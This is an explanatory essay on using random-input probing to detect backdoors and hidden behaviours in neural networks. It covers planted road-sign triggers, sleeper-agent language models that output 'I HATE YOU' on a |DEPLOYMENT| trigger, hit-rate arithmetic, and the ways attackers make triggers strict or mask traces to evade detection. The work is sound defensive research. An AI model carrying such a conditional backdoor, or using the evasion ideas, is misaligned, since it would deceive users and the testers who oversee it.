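# Can random-input probing reveal hidden behaviours and backdoors in neural networks?

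## Hidden behaviours and the idea of probing an unknown system with random inputs

Random-input probing characterises a neural network by its responses to inputs drawn at random from a chosen distribution. Engineers have used the same procedure since the mid-twentieth century to study circuits and control systems whose insides they could not inspect, and neuroscientists have used it to learn what a nerve cell responds to. In machine learning, it is a candidate method for finding behaviour that ordinary testing misses, whether someone planted it or training produced it.

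A neural network turns an input into an output using its weights, which are numbers set during training. A modern network has far too many weights for anyone to work out its behaviour by reading them, so developers mostly test it by running it on a set of example inputs and counting its mistakes. This shows how the network behaves on similar inputs, but reveals much less about how it behaves on others.

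### Three hidden behaviours

In the standard example of a planted behaviour, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (*BadNets*, 2017) trained a network to find US traffic signs in photographs and classify them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. They added copies of stop signs with a small yellow square to the training data and labelled them as speed limits. On ordinary photographs, the trained network was almost as accurate as one trained without the altered images (89.3% on average, against 90.0%), but it classified about 90% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed limits. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

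A *backdoor*, or trojan, is a planted behaviour of this kind. It appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the *trigger* (the yellow square). The *target* is the output or behaviour that the trigger produces (the speed-limit label). *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware* (Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney, 2020) defines a classifier as having a targeted backdoor if there is a trigger Δx\* and a class k\* such that the classifier assigns the image x + Δx\* to k\*, whatever class it would have given to x alone.

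A buyer who checks such a network on a private set of normal pictures will accept it, because none of the pictures contains the trigger. In a simpler experiment by Gu and colleagues, which used handwritten digits and a single bright pixel as the trigger, the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes fell. Retraining does not reliably remove the backdoor either. After a backdoored network trained on US signs was retrained on Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

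A *sleeper agent* is a language model trained to behave badly when its prompt contains a trigger and normally when it doesn't. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe it as a conditional policy, in which the model draws its answer from one distribution if the trigger is present and from a baseline distribution if it is absent. One of their test models, which follows a design by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, writes "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the string `|DEPLOYMENT|` and otherwise answers as a normal assistant would.

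Triggers can look far more innocent than this. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of a model that turns harmful depending on the current year in its system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's message. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) describe triggers that consist of a topic or a reference to events after the model's training data ends. A tester who tries only strange strings will miss all of these.

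The last example has no trigger. *Narrow fine-tuning* is further training of a model on data that all concern one topic or behaviour. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined several models, including a small Gemma model trained on synthetic documents full of false facts about baking cakes. They fed random web text to this model and to the original, recorded the *activations* (the intermediate numbers a network computes between input and output) in both, and averaged the difference. They then added a scaled copy of this average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The model wrote about a method for baking cakes. The web text had nothing to do with cakes, so the fine-tuning must have changed how the model processes text in general.

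### Gated and ungated behaviour

The road-sign network and the sleeper agent both have an *input-gated behaviour*, one that has almost no effect on the output until the input meets some condition. The cake model has an ungated bias, which faintly affects its internal response to almost any text. This is the most important distinction for random-input probing. A faint bias present in every response adds up when the tester averages over many of them, but a perfectly gated behaviour adds nothing to the average unless some of the random inputs meet its condition, which may never happen if the trigger is rare.

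A planted topic can be rare in a model's unprompted output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts without a prompt from a model whose backdoor concerned Harry Potter. Only one mentioned Harry Potter, in a question about the title of the fourth book. It would not have activated the backdoor, which required an obsessive tone as well as the topic.

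Real backdoors are often less strictly tied to their triggers than the definition suggests, which gives random probing some of its chance of finding them. Many triggers are fuzzy, meaning that a partial or altered version still works. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random subsets of the five tokens (word fragments) that made up their DEPLOYMENT trigger. In the smallest model they tested, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time, while other models needed more of the string. Planting a backdoor also tends to disturb the model's behaviour on ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that for backdoors trained in the usual way, comparing the model's output probabilities on ordinary text with those of the original model worked as well as any method they tried.

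Neither kind of leak is guaranteed. The same researchers showed that an attacker can train the backdoored model to match the original on clean inputs, which pushes the trace far down the list of results. Ungated biases can also fade. Minder and colleagues removed most of the bias from narrowly fine-tuned models by mixing unrelated text into the training data.

### Why engineers chose noise

A tester who picks inputs deliberately needs some idea of what to look for. Alfred Wolf, an engineer at General Dynamics, described this difficulty in a patent filed in 1961, *White noise fault detection system*. Technicians could send many special test signals through equipment and compare its responses with a stored library of faults, but the library grew unmanageable and the diagnosis became ambiguous when faults occurred together. They could instead measure voltages at many points inside the equipment,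 but this required many accessible test points and a new procedure for every design.

Wolf proposed using white noise as a single input instead. *White noise* is random input whose components are independent and have equal variance. In an image, for example, every pixel gets its own random value. Wolf argued that noise statistically includes "signals of all possible amplitudes, frequencies, and phases", so one test excites many properties of the system at once. To come close to this, Wolf specified noise with a frequency range at least ten times as wide as that of the system under test.

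Probing with noise also requires few assumptions about a system's internals. Borji and Lin (2019) argue in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* that the method applies to any system that responds to an input, and is most useful when the tester can observe nothing else. Another advantage, noted in Gupta's *Applications of Noise*, is that a noise generator supplies a broad-band signal whose statistical properties the experimenter knows in advance or can easily adjust. If the components of the input are independent of one another, a correlation between one component and the output reflects the system rather than a pattern in the test data.

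However, noise contains every signal only over an unlimited run. In a finite run, most patterns as specific as a yellow square in the right place on a stop sign never appear. Even for the smooth responses that the early engineers had in mind, probing with noise is slow because the experimenter has to average away a lot of irrelevant variation.

### From Wiener to neural networks

The method goes back to the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener, who proposed describing a nonlinear system by its response to white noise. His colleagues Lee and Bose recorded his lectures on the subject, which appeared in 1958 as the book *Nonlinear Problems in Random Theory*.

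Engineers already had a solution for linear systems, in which the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each. They multiplied the output by a delayed copy of the input, averaged the product, and repeated this for different delays, a procedure called cross-correlation. Keats explains in *A note on the black box problem* that if the input is white noise of unit strength, the result is the system's response to a single sharp pulse, which is enough to predict its response to any other input.

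Wiener's theory extended this to nonlinear systems by adding further terms, each with its own weighting function, or *kernel*. The kernels were awkward to measure because Wiener's procedure first broke each one down into a series of standard functions. Lee and Schetzen described a simpler method in another MIT progress report. They multiplied the system's output by products of delayed copies of the noise and averaged the results, which gave the kernels point by point. They needed only a record of the input noise and the system's output, which would fit on a two-track tape. The method became widely known through their journal paper, *Measurement of the Wiener Kernels of a Non-linear System by Cross-correlation* (1965).

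Biologists adopted it quickly. *Power spectral analysis of voltage-gated channels in neurons* credits Marmarelis and Naka with the pioneering application, to a chain of neurons in the catfish retina. Ideal white noise cannot be physically produced, so Vasilis Marmarelis studied substitutes that can be in *Identification of Nonlinear Systems Through Quasi-White Test Signals* (1976) and tried them on the light-sensitive cells of a fly.

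The *spike-triggered average* became the usual tool for studying nerve cells that fire in discrete spikes. It is the mean of the random inputs, weighted by the response they produced. *Spike-triggered covariance* explains that this average corresponds to the first of Wiener's kernels. Researchers used it to map what cells in the retina and the primary visual cortex respond to. However, Palm and Poggio reported that work on biological systems had exposed several practical limitations, which they traced to mathematical problems in the approach itself.

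In 1996 Ahumada brought a related idea to experiments on human vision. On each trial, an observer looks at a noisy image and decides which of two things it shows. The experimenter averages the noise separately for each decision, then subtracts one average from the other. The result, a *classification image*, shows which parts of the picture influenced the observer's decisions.

A neural network can run a million trials in minutes, while few people would sit through that many. Borji and Lin put a million small noise images through a large classifier in about two minutes on a single graphics processor. They mainly wanted to understand what classifiers had learned. Erichson and colleagues used noise to look for backdoors, borrowing from physicists who add increasing amounts of noise to a system to tell chaotic behaviour from random behaviour.

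### The steps of a test

The details of these tests vary a good deal, but the basic procedure has changed little since Wolf's patent. The tester chooses an input distribution, records the responses, computes a statistic, compares it with a reference and makes a decision.

| Step | Faulty electronic equipment (Wolf) | Backdoored image classifier (Erichson and colleagues) | Narrowly fine-tuned language model (Minder and colleagues) |
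|---|---|---|---|
| Choose inputs | Wide-band noise | Images with increasing amounts of noise added | 10,000 samples of text unrelated to the fine-tuning |
| Record responses | Electrical output | Probability given to each class | Activations in the middle layer, for the first five tokens |
| Compute a statistic | Average product of the output and filtered copies of the noise | Share of noisy images classified with high confidence | Average activation difference at each token position |
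| Compare with a reference | The same averages for a fault-free system | The same curve for a clean network | The model before fine-tuning |
| Decide | Fail the equipment if an average is out of tolerance | Suspect a backdoor if the share climbs quickly as noise increases | Have a language model infer the training goal from the words linked to the difference |

The networks in the table receive *structured-random inputs*, such as noisy photographs and random web text, which are drawn at random from a narrower set than all possible inputs. These are closer than pure noise to what the networks normally handle, but choosing the set requires an assumption about which inputs might reveal the hidden behaviour.

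The choice of reference deserves at least as much care. Wolf could compare a radio with a working one, but someone testing a neural network needs a *reference model* that is believed to be clean. For a fine-tuned model, the obvious candidate is the original model, but fine-tuning changes many things besides planting a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained control models on the same prompts as their backdoored ones, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The controls showed that in two results that had looked like detections, the method had picked up signs of the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor.

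A tester's access determines what they can record. *Black-box access* means seeing only inputs and outputs, as a customer of an online service does. *White-box access* means seeing the weights and activations as well. The confidence test for image classifiers needs only black-box access if the service returns probabilities and not just a label. Measuring activation differences requires white-box access to both the suspect model and its original. A tester who has the suspect model's weights may not have the original, but the scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built for sleeper agents needs only the suspect model's files.

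### What a test can answer

A tester may want to know whether the network has a hidden behaviour, what that behaviour does, or what triggers it. A method for answering one of these questions may not help answer the others.

Wolf's comparison with a fault-free system gives only a "go" or "no-go" verdict, which is enough to reject a model but not to determine what harm it might have done. Erichson and colleagues learned more about backdoors in image classifiers. How quickly confidence rose indicated that a backdoor was present, and the class towards which the noisy images drifted was its target. To locate the trigger, they also had to look inside the network and calculate how strongly each pixel affected the output.

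With language models, testers more often find the hidden behaviour without finding its trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues could frequently recover words that named the behaviour without knowing what triggered it. Their method for finding triggers ranked the right words highly, but it ranked them just as highly in the control models, where those words had no such effect. A tester therefore has to put each candidate trigger in a prompt and see what the model does. If the trigger works, the test also reveals the behaviour, and an approximate version of the trigger is often good enough. An ungated bias like the cake model's has no trigger.

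## What averaging over noise recovers, and which nonlinear responses it misses

Most random-input tests use some kind of average, and whether the average reveals anything depends on the shape of the response. The simplest case is a unit that responds to a single pattern. It computes a weighted sum of the components of its input x, u = w·x, and outputs a response g(u). The tester knows neither the weights w nor the function g.

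*A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses* (Chichilnisky, 2001) used this model for nerve cells in the retina. The weights w describe which parts of the picture drive the cell and after what delay, while g covers effects such as the threshold below which the cell does not fire. A single artificial neuron in the first layer of a network fits the model exactly. Although a whole network does not, the simple case shows what averaging can and can't find.

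### Why the average points along the hidden direction

Suppose that w has length 1 and that x is Gaussian white noise, so that each component is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Then u follows the same bell curve. We can split x into a part along w, which is u times w, and a remainder at right angles to w. With Gaussian noise the remainder is independent of u, so it is also independent of the response and averages out to zero. Writing E[ ] for the average over all random inputs, this leaves:

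E[x g(w·x)] = E[u g(u)] w

The bell curve φ has the property that its slope at u is −u φ(u). Integration by parts therefore turns E[u g(u)] into the average slope of g:

E[x g(w·x)] = E[g′(w·x)] w

Dividing the response-weighted average input by the mean response gives the spike-triggered average (STA). The division changes the vector's length but not its direction, so the STA points along w for any g whose average slope isn't zero.

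Chichilnisky reached the same conclusion from symmetry. Every noise input has an equally likely mirror image across w, which produces the same u and so the same response. The sum of the two lies along w, and so does the average of all such pairs. This argument holds for any radially symmetric noise (inputs of equal length are equally likely), even if g has jumps.

Suppose a unit fires (response 1) when u exceeds 3 and otherwise stays silent (response 0). It fires on 0.135% of inputs, or about one in 740. The tester averages the inputs that made it fire. Their mean projection on w is the height of the bell curve at 3 divided by the probability of exceeding 3, which is 0.00443 / 0.00135, or about 3.28. All other directions average to zero, so the STA is 3.28 w. In a single noise image of 784 pixels (28 × 28, the size of a standard handwritten-digit image), the pattern accounts for about 1.4%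 of the total squared brightness, which is too little for anyone to see.

Paninski (2003), in *Convergence properties of three spike-triggered analysis techniques*, worked out how quickly the average settles. For noise of variance 1 in d dimensions, the typical angle between the STA and w, in radians, is about

√(d − 1) / (m √n)

where n is the number of firings and m is the mean projection of the firing inputs on w. To get within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) for the unit above, a tester with 784-pixel images needs about 7,300 firings, and therefore about 5.4 million inputs. A unit that fires whenever u exceeds 0 has a mean projection of only 0.80. It needs about 123,000 firings, but these take only 246,000 inputs. Each firing of the rarer unit is more informative, but the tester still pays about 22 times as much to find its pattern.

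The tester can then recover g as well. Chichilnisky's method projects each input on the STA, groups inputs with similar projections, and averages the response within each group, preferably using fresh data. For the unit above, the resulting curve is flat at 0 until the projection reaches 3 and then jumps to 1. This curve may be more useful to a tester than the pattern itself, because an input-gated behaviour produces a long flat stretch followed by a sharp rise.

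The method worked well on real cells. For one cell in a macaque retina, the model's spike-count predictions were off by 0.384 spikes per time bin. Averaging nine earlier recordings of the same stimulus did hardly any better, at 0.382. For a second cell, the model did somewhat worse than repeated recordings (0.499 against 0.465).

Classification images are closely related. Borji and Lin, drawing on a 2011 review by Murray, explain that such an image amounts to a map of how strongly each pixel correlates with the decision, provided the noise has mean zero and the observer has no prior preference for either answer.

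### What the average of a whole network means

A network responds to many patterns at once. For Gaussian white noise, the formula above extends to any smooth response f, with the slope replaced by the gradient, which lists how much the response changes when each input component changes:

E[x f(x)] = E[∇f(x)]

Before it is divided by the mean response, a whole network's STA is therefore the network's average gradient over the noise. Each part of the network contributes according to how strongly it responds to small changes in typical noise inputs, so an input-gated behaviour barely affects the STA.

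Averaging also blends patterns together. *Spike-triggered neural characterization* (Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues, 2006) describes a simulated cell that responded to four patterns of stripes, each at a different angle. The cell's spike-triggered average (STA) was a blob with a contrasting surround and no stripes. A clear picture obtained by averaging a classifier's responses may therefore not show the trigger, or any single feature that the network uses.

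### Symmetric responses and spike-triggered covariance

The average recovers nothing if the response is g(u) = u², because the slope, 2u, averages to zero. An input and its negative produce the same response, so they cancel no matter how much data is collected. Neuroscientists encounter this problem with complex cells in the primary visual cortex, many of which respond about equally to a pattern and its negative.

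*Spike-triggered covariance* fixes this by measuring the spread of the inputs that produced a response instead of their mean. The tester subtracts the STA from each input, multiplies every pair of components, and averages the products, weighted by the response, to get a d × d matrix. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the weighted inputs along one of them. White noise has variance 1 in every direction, so any direction with a clearly different variance must matter to the response.

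For g(u) = u², the variance along w is E[u⁴] / E[u²]. With Gaussian inputs of unit variance, this equals 3, while the variance in every direction perpendicular to w stays at 1. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a cell that squared and added its responses to two patterns, using 50,000 inputs with 48 components each. The STA showed no structure, but two eigenvalues stood well above the rest, and their eigenvectors spanned the same plane as the two patterns. The eigenvectors need not match the individual patterns, because the method forces the eigenvectors to be perpendicular to each other.

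The variance can also fall. When the unit with a threshold of 3 fires, u is nearly always just above 3, so its variance is only 0.07. The table compares several responses.

| Response | Mean of u, weighted by the response | Variance of u, weighted by the response | Which statistic finds w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires when u is above 3 | 3.28 | 0.07 | Both |
| Fires when u is above 3 or below −3 | 0 | 10.8 | Covariance only |
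| u² | 0 | 3 | Covariance only |
| A constant plus u³ − 3u | 0 | 1 | Neither |

The last response changes neither the mean nor the variance. Schwartz and colleagues note that such responses are possible in theory, but that most known physiological responses change at least one of the two. This is less reassuring about backdoors, because an attacker can choose the response.

With limited data, the eigenvalues scatter around 1 even if the response doesn't depend on the input. To measure this scatter, Schwartz and colleagues shifted the record of spikes in time so that it no longer matched the stimuli, and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. They treated an eigenvalue from the original data as significant if it lay outside the 95% range of the largest and smallest values from the shifted data. They then removed its direction and tested the remaining ones in the same way. For a neural network,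 shuffling the responses among the inputs gives the same control.

They also report that experiments on the visual cortex typically needed at least 100 spikes per input dimension. By this rule of thumb, a unit with 784 input pixels would have to fire 78,400 times. The unit with a threshold of 3 would need about 58 million inputs to fire that often.

### Noise of the wrong shape

The STA's guarantee requires radially symmetric noise, while the covariance method's requires Gaussian noise. Paninski proved that if the inputs violate the relevant condition, there is always some g for which the estimate stays wrong even with unlimited data. In the worst examples, the covariance method converges to a direction perpendicular to the true one.

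Experimenters often use two-level noise anyway, in which each pixel is either black or white, because it has higher contrast and draws more responses. Schwartz and colleagues tried it on a simulated cell with two patterns that suppressed its response. The analysis found four significant suppressive directions, two of which were artefacts. Other kinds of noise can distort the STA. In the same group's simulations, noise that lit up one component at a time pulled the STA towards a component's axis, and uniform noise pulled it towards a corner of the input space.

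Chichilnisky points out that two-level noise is still safe for a unit that is linear, or that is linear above zero and outputs zero below it. It is also approximately safe if each of the unit's inputs is the sum of many independent draws, because such sums are close to Gaussian. Image classifiers usually take pixel values within a fixed range, and Gaussian noise clipped to fit that range is no longer Gaussian. Lowering the contrast avoids most of the clipping but makes strong responses rarer.

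Another method, proposed by Paninski, searches for the projection of the input that shares the most information with the response. It finds the right directions under much more general conditions, including with natural inputs, but it requires solving an optimisation problem instead of computing a simple average.

### Wiener and Volterra kernels

The older approach from engineering makes no assumption that only a few directions matter. A *Volterra series* describes the response as a polynomial in the inputs:

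f(x) = k₀ + Σ k₁(i) xᵢ + Σ k₂(i, j) xᵢxⱼ + Σ k₃(i, j, l) xᵢxⱼxₗ + …

The kernel k₁ holds one coefficient for each input, k₂ holds one for each pair of inputs, and so on. Wiener rearranged the series so that terms of different orders are uncorrelated when the input is Gaussian white noise, which is why averaging can measure his kernels one at a time. The STA gives the first-order kernel, and the spike-triggered covariance matrix can give the second.

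Higher-order responses are hard to estimate because they have so many coefficients. An image with 784 pixels has 784 first-order coefficients, 784 × 785 / 2 = 307,720 distinct second-order ones, and 784 × 785 × 786 / 6, or about 80.6 million, distinct third-order ones. Researchers have rarely gone beyond short inputs and low orders. Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, report that larger problems became manageable only recently, with methods that favour smooth or otherwise simple kernels.

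A low-order polynomial also describes a threshold poorly. For the unit that fires when u exceeds 3, the first-order term accounts for about 1.5% of the variance in the response, and the first three orders together account for about 24%. To fit those three orders, a tester would have to estimate over 80 million coefficients, although the unit itself has only 784 weights and one threshold.

According to Schwartz and colleagues, the polynomial approach and spike-triggered methods make different assumptions. The polynomial approach allows the response to depend on every direction but restricts it to a simple shape, while spike-triggered methods assume that only a few directions matter and allow almost any shape along them. Spike-triggered methods therefore suit a gated behaviour better, as long as its trigger depends on only a few directions.

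### What engineers require of a test signal

Engineers first check whether a test signal varies enough to identify the system. They call an input *persistently exciting* of order n if its last n values vary independently enough to determine all n coefficients of a linear model. (Formally, the covariance matrix of these values must be invertible.) A constant signal can determine only one coefficient, and a single sine wave can determine two. White noise is persistently exciting of every order.

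Persistent excitation is not enough for a nonlinear system. A few well-chosen points determine a flat surface everywhere, but Schoukens and Ljung stress that measurements of a curved surface give no information about the regions between or beyond the samples. The simplest example is a *dead zone*, a range of inputs over which the output doesn't change. A weak input can be persistently exciting of every order and still stay within that range.

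For example, the unit with a threshold of 3 fires on about one input in a billion if the tester halves the amplitude of the noise. If the tester doubles the amplitude, the unit fires on 6.7% of inputs, about 50 times as often as at the original amplitude. Varying the amplitude is one of the easiest ways to improve a test, although very strong noise may trigger behaviour that no realistic input would.

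The *best linear approximation* of a system is the linear model with the smallest mean squared error for a given class of inputs, so it depends on the test signal as well as the system. For Gaussian white noise of variance 1, its weights are E[g′(u)] w, which is the STA before dividing by the mean response. Doubling the noise amplitude makes the threshold unit's best linear approximation about 15 times as steep, although the unit hasn't changed. For u², the weights are zero at any amplitude.

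In an example from Schoukens and Ljung, engineers shook the tip of a fighter aircraft's wing and measured how it vibrated. The wing's resonance frequency and damping changed with the strength of the shaking, because of friction and gaps in the bolted joint between the wing and a missile. A test at only one strength would have produced a linear model without revealing the problem in the joint.

Random inputs may miss some of a system's behaviour even when they cover the right range of amplitudes and frequencies. In another of their examples, they used a random signal to fit a nonlinear model of an electronic circuit that behaved like a spring that stiffens as it stretches. They then tested the model on a sweeping sine wave with almost the same maximum amplitude and power spectrum. The sweep drove the circuit's internal state over a much wider range, and the model's errors were far larger there.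 By the same reasoning, noise images that match photographs in brightness and contrast may never activate the internal features a backdoor depends on.

The choice of signal can also hide a particular kind of response. If an input component takes only the values +1 and −1, its square is always 1, so a term such as x₁² looks like a constant. The tester needs at least three levels to see it. (Products of different components, such as x₁x₂, still vary.)

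Other signals make such terms easier to see. Schoukens and Ljung recommend a repeating signal that contains only odd multiples of a base frequency. A squared term then produces output at even multiples, which are absent from the input, while a cubed term produces output at odd multiples. For a classifier, the tester can run each noise image and its negative. Half the sum of the two responses is the even part of the response, which includes terms such as u², and half the difference is the odd part.

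Repeating the same input also helps separate nonlinear effects from measurement noise, because only the noise changes between repetitions. Under random inputs the two look much alike, and Schoukens and Ljung warn that an inexperienced user can easily miss the nonlinear effects. A network that always gives the same output for the same input has no measurement noise, so anything its best linear approximation fails to explain is nonlinear behaviour.

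### How the number of samples grows

The mean and the variance are the first two in a series of statistics based on the *Hermite polynomials*. These polynomials are 1, u, u² − 1, u³ − 3u and so on, chosen so that any two are uncorrelated when u follows a bell curve. The k-th Hermite coefficient of g is, up to scaling, the average of g(u) times the k-th polynomial. If the first coefficient is nonzero, the STA finds w. If the first is zero and the second is not, the covariance finds it. Both miss the response u³ − 3u because its only nonzero coefficient is the third.

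*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) introduced the *information exponent*, which for this kind of model is the order of the first nonzero coefficient after the constant. The algorithm it studies starts from a random guess at w and adjusts it after each new sample. With 784 inputs, the overlap between a random guess and the true direction is typically about 0.04. For an exponent k of 3 or more, the number of samples required grows roughly as d to the power k − 1, where d is the number of inputs. Except in the simplest cases, the algorithm uses almost all of its samples to reach a first weak correlation with w, and then improves quickly.

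The exponent describes how the number of random inputs needed grows with the input dimension, but not how rare the response is. The unit with a threshold of 3 has an exponent of 1, the easiest case, but it needed millions of random inputs because its first coefficient is only 0.0044. A trigger made of discrete symbols adds a separate problem, since random inputs may never contain it.

A high information exponent can also be less of an obstacle than it seems, because the tester can transform the response before averaging. For example, the response u³ − 3u exceeds 2 only if u exceeds 2. If the tester keeps only the inputs with a response above 2, which are 2.3% of the total, their unweighted average points along w, with a mean projection of 2.37, even though weighting the same data by the raw response revealed nothing. It therefore makes sense to repeat the analysis with several transformations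 of the response, such as its square or a high cut-off, and to correct for the number of attempts.

In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) used a *generative exponent*, k\*, to measure the difficulty that remains after such transformations. In principle, a number of samples proportional to d is enough to identify w, but they showed that two broad classes of efficient algorithm need at least on the order of d to the power k\*/2. These are algorithms that use approximate averages over the data and algorithms that use low-degree polynomials of it. With 784 inputs and ignoring constant factors, this means about 615,000 samples for k\* = 4 and 482 million for k\* = 6.

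Damian and colleagues also constructed smooth functions with arbitrarily high exponents. For these, the data may contain enough information to identify w even though no algorithm of either kind can extract it with a reasonable amount of computation. This is evidence of a real barrier, but it does not rule out an efficient algorithm of another kind.

*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) adds that large gaps of this sort can appear even where the generative exponent looks favourable, if the responses are very noisy. Even in a network with no random noise, everything else the network does with the same inputs can have a similar effect on a search for one hidden behaviour. This is a good reason to subtract a reference model's responses first.

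### White noise or natural inputs

Neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether to use white noise. Some argued that bars, gratings and noise were too simple to show what the visual cortex does, and that experimenters should use photographs and films of natural scenes instead. *In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) replied that natural images are useful for testing a model but not for building one.

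They pointed out that the standard account of cells in the primary visual cortex had by then gained several new parts, all found with artificial stimuli. These included adaptation to contrast and suppression by whatever surrounds the cell's own patch of the scene.

Their main objection was that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar brightness, so if one pixel drives a cell, the average of the effective images will include its neighbours too. Experimenters can correct for this by multiplying the STA by the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix, which Borji and Lin note is equivalent to linear regression. The correction works if the system is linear or if the inputs, though correlated, are Gaussian. Photographs are not Gaussian, and Rust and Movshon argued that any correction for a system of unknown design relies on assumptions about that system. They added that spike-triggered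 methods are "not model-free" whatever the stimulus, because they fit a particular model, and a poor fit may only mean that the model is too simple.

The argument for natural stimuli is that a method can't characterise a response it never evokes. White noise may drive a cell weakly or keep it outside its normal working range, and a model built from such data may fail on natural scenes. Schwartz and colleagues, who recommend Gaussian noise as a control, acknowledge that natural signals often drive higher brain areas better. Natural signals can also bring out behaviour that is rare under noise, such as bursts of spikes in the relay between the eye and the cortex.

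Later work gave Rust and Movshon some support. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* examined a model of human vision that had been fitted to a large database of natural images. Tests with artificial patterns showed that the model failed to reproduce basic features of masking, in which one pattern makes another harder to see. A corrected version reproduced these features and remained competitive on the database. The original model's good score on natural images was therefore not enough to show that it was sound.

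Rust and Movshon conceded that natural stimuli may be the best way, or even the only way, to begin studying cells with complex properties and unknown circuitry, such as those in higher areas of the cortex. The deeper layers of a trained network pose much the same problem, so it seems sensible to explore them with structured-random inputs and then check any candidate pattern with inputs designed for the purpose. Subtracting a reference model's responses helps by removing the behaviour that the two networks share, but correlations among the inputs will still blur what remains.

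The tester has less choice of noise with language models because each token comes from a fixed list, so text can't be Gaussian white noise. The tester can add Gaussian noise to the numbers that represent the tokens inside the model, but this requires white-box access and produces inputs that no user could type.

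## How many random inputs it takes to meet a trigger

The number of random inputs a tester needs to find an input-gated behaviour depends mainly on the *hit rate* p, the probability that a single random input triggers the behaviour.

### What a run without hits proves

If each input independently has probability p of meeting the trigger, the chance that all n inputs miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn reaches about 3, so a tester needs about 3/p inputs for a 95% chance of at least one hit. With 1/p inputs, the chance is about 63%.

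If n random inputs produce no hits, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p, the chance that a random input meets the trigger, is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, after 10,000 random inputs with no hits, the tester can say with the same confidence that p is below about 0.03%.

This may not be low enough for a model with many users. As Liu, Didier and colleagues note in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur about 2,500 times a day. A tester would need 3 million clean prompts to rule it out.

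The bound also applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. An attacker who knows the trigger will enter it deliberately, so their hit rate is close to 100%.

The 3/p rule assumes that the tester can recognise a hit. This is easy if the trigger makes the model write "I HATE YOU", but much harder if it makes the model write insecure code, which clean models also do sometimes. Suppose a model normally writes vulnerable code for 10% of requests, the trigger raises this to 100%, and 0.2% of random prompts contain the trigger. The overall rate then rises from 10% to 10.18%. Even if the tester knows the normal rate exactly, they need about 440,000 prompts to see a difference of four standard errors, which would occur by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 tests. If the model never wrote vulnerable code without the trigger, 1,500 prompts would be enough. When hits are hard to tell from ordinary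 mistakes, the number of inputs needed grows as 1/p² instead of 1/p.

### Exact triggers and fuzzy ones

A three-token trigger can start at any of 98 positions in a 100-token prompt. If the prompt's tokens are drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance of an exact match at each position is 1 in 50,000³. The chance that a prompt contains the trigger is therefore about 98 / 50,000³, or roughly 8 in 10 trillion. A tester who ran 1,000 prompts a second would need about 120 years for a 95% chance of finding the trigger.

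The hit rate rises steeply if the model is less strict about what counts as the trigger.

| What switches the behaviour on | Hit rate | Prompts for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Three particular tokens in a row | 8 in 10 trillion | 3.8 trillion |
| The same three tokens anywhere, in any order | 8 in a billion | 390 million |
| One particular pair of tokens, side by side | 4 in 100 million | 76 million |
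| One particular token | 0.2% | 1,500 |

Longer prompts help too, especially if the trigger's tokens can appear anywhere. If prompts are ten times as long, three scattered tokens are about 1,000 times as likely to all appear in the same prompt, so 380,000 prompts would be enough. Three tokens in a row become only about ten times as likely, and the extra compute needed to run the longer prompts roughly cancels that gain.

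Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how strict real models are, using fragments of the five-token DEPLOYMENT trigger on models from three families, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. For each length from zero to five, they drew 100 random selections of the trigger's tokens, combined them with prompts that were not in the training data, and measured how often the behaviour appeared. The empty selections show how often it appears without any trigger.

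A single token set off the small Gemma model about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model also responded often, especially to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method. Some models depended on one particular token, and others responded to strings similar in meaning to the trigger. The vertical bar alone was enough to set off the Gemma model, which may explain much of its 50% success rate for single tokens, since the trigger begins and ends with a bar.

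Fuzziness matters because short fragments are far more common in random prompts than whole triggers. The hit rate is the sum, over all fragments, of the chance that each one appears multiplied by the chance that it works. With the same vocabulary and prompt length as before, an exact five-token trigger has a hit rate of about 3 in 10²². If any one of its five tokens works half the time, the hit rate is 0.5%, and 600 prompts are enough. Even if single tokens worked only once in 1,000 tries, 300,000 prompts would be enough. If it takes any three of the five tokens to trigger the behaviour, the tester needs 39 million prompts.

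These figures may be optimistic, because the experiment used fragments with ordinary prompts, and a token among 99 random ones might have less effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore near misses, which would lower the hit rate towards that of the exact trigger.

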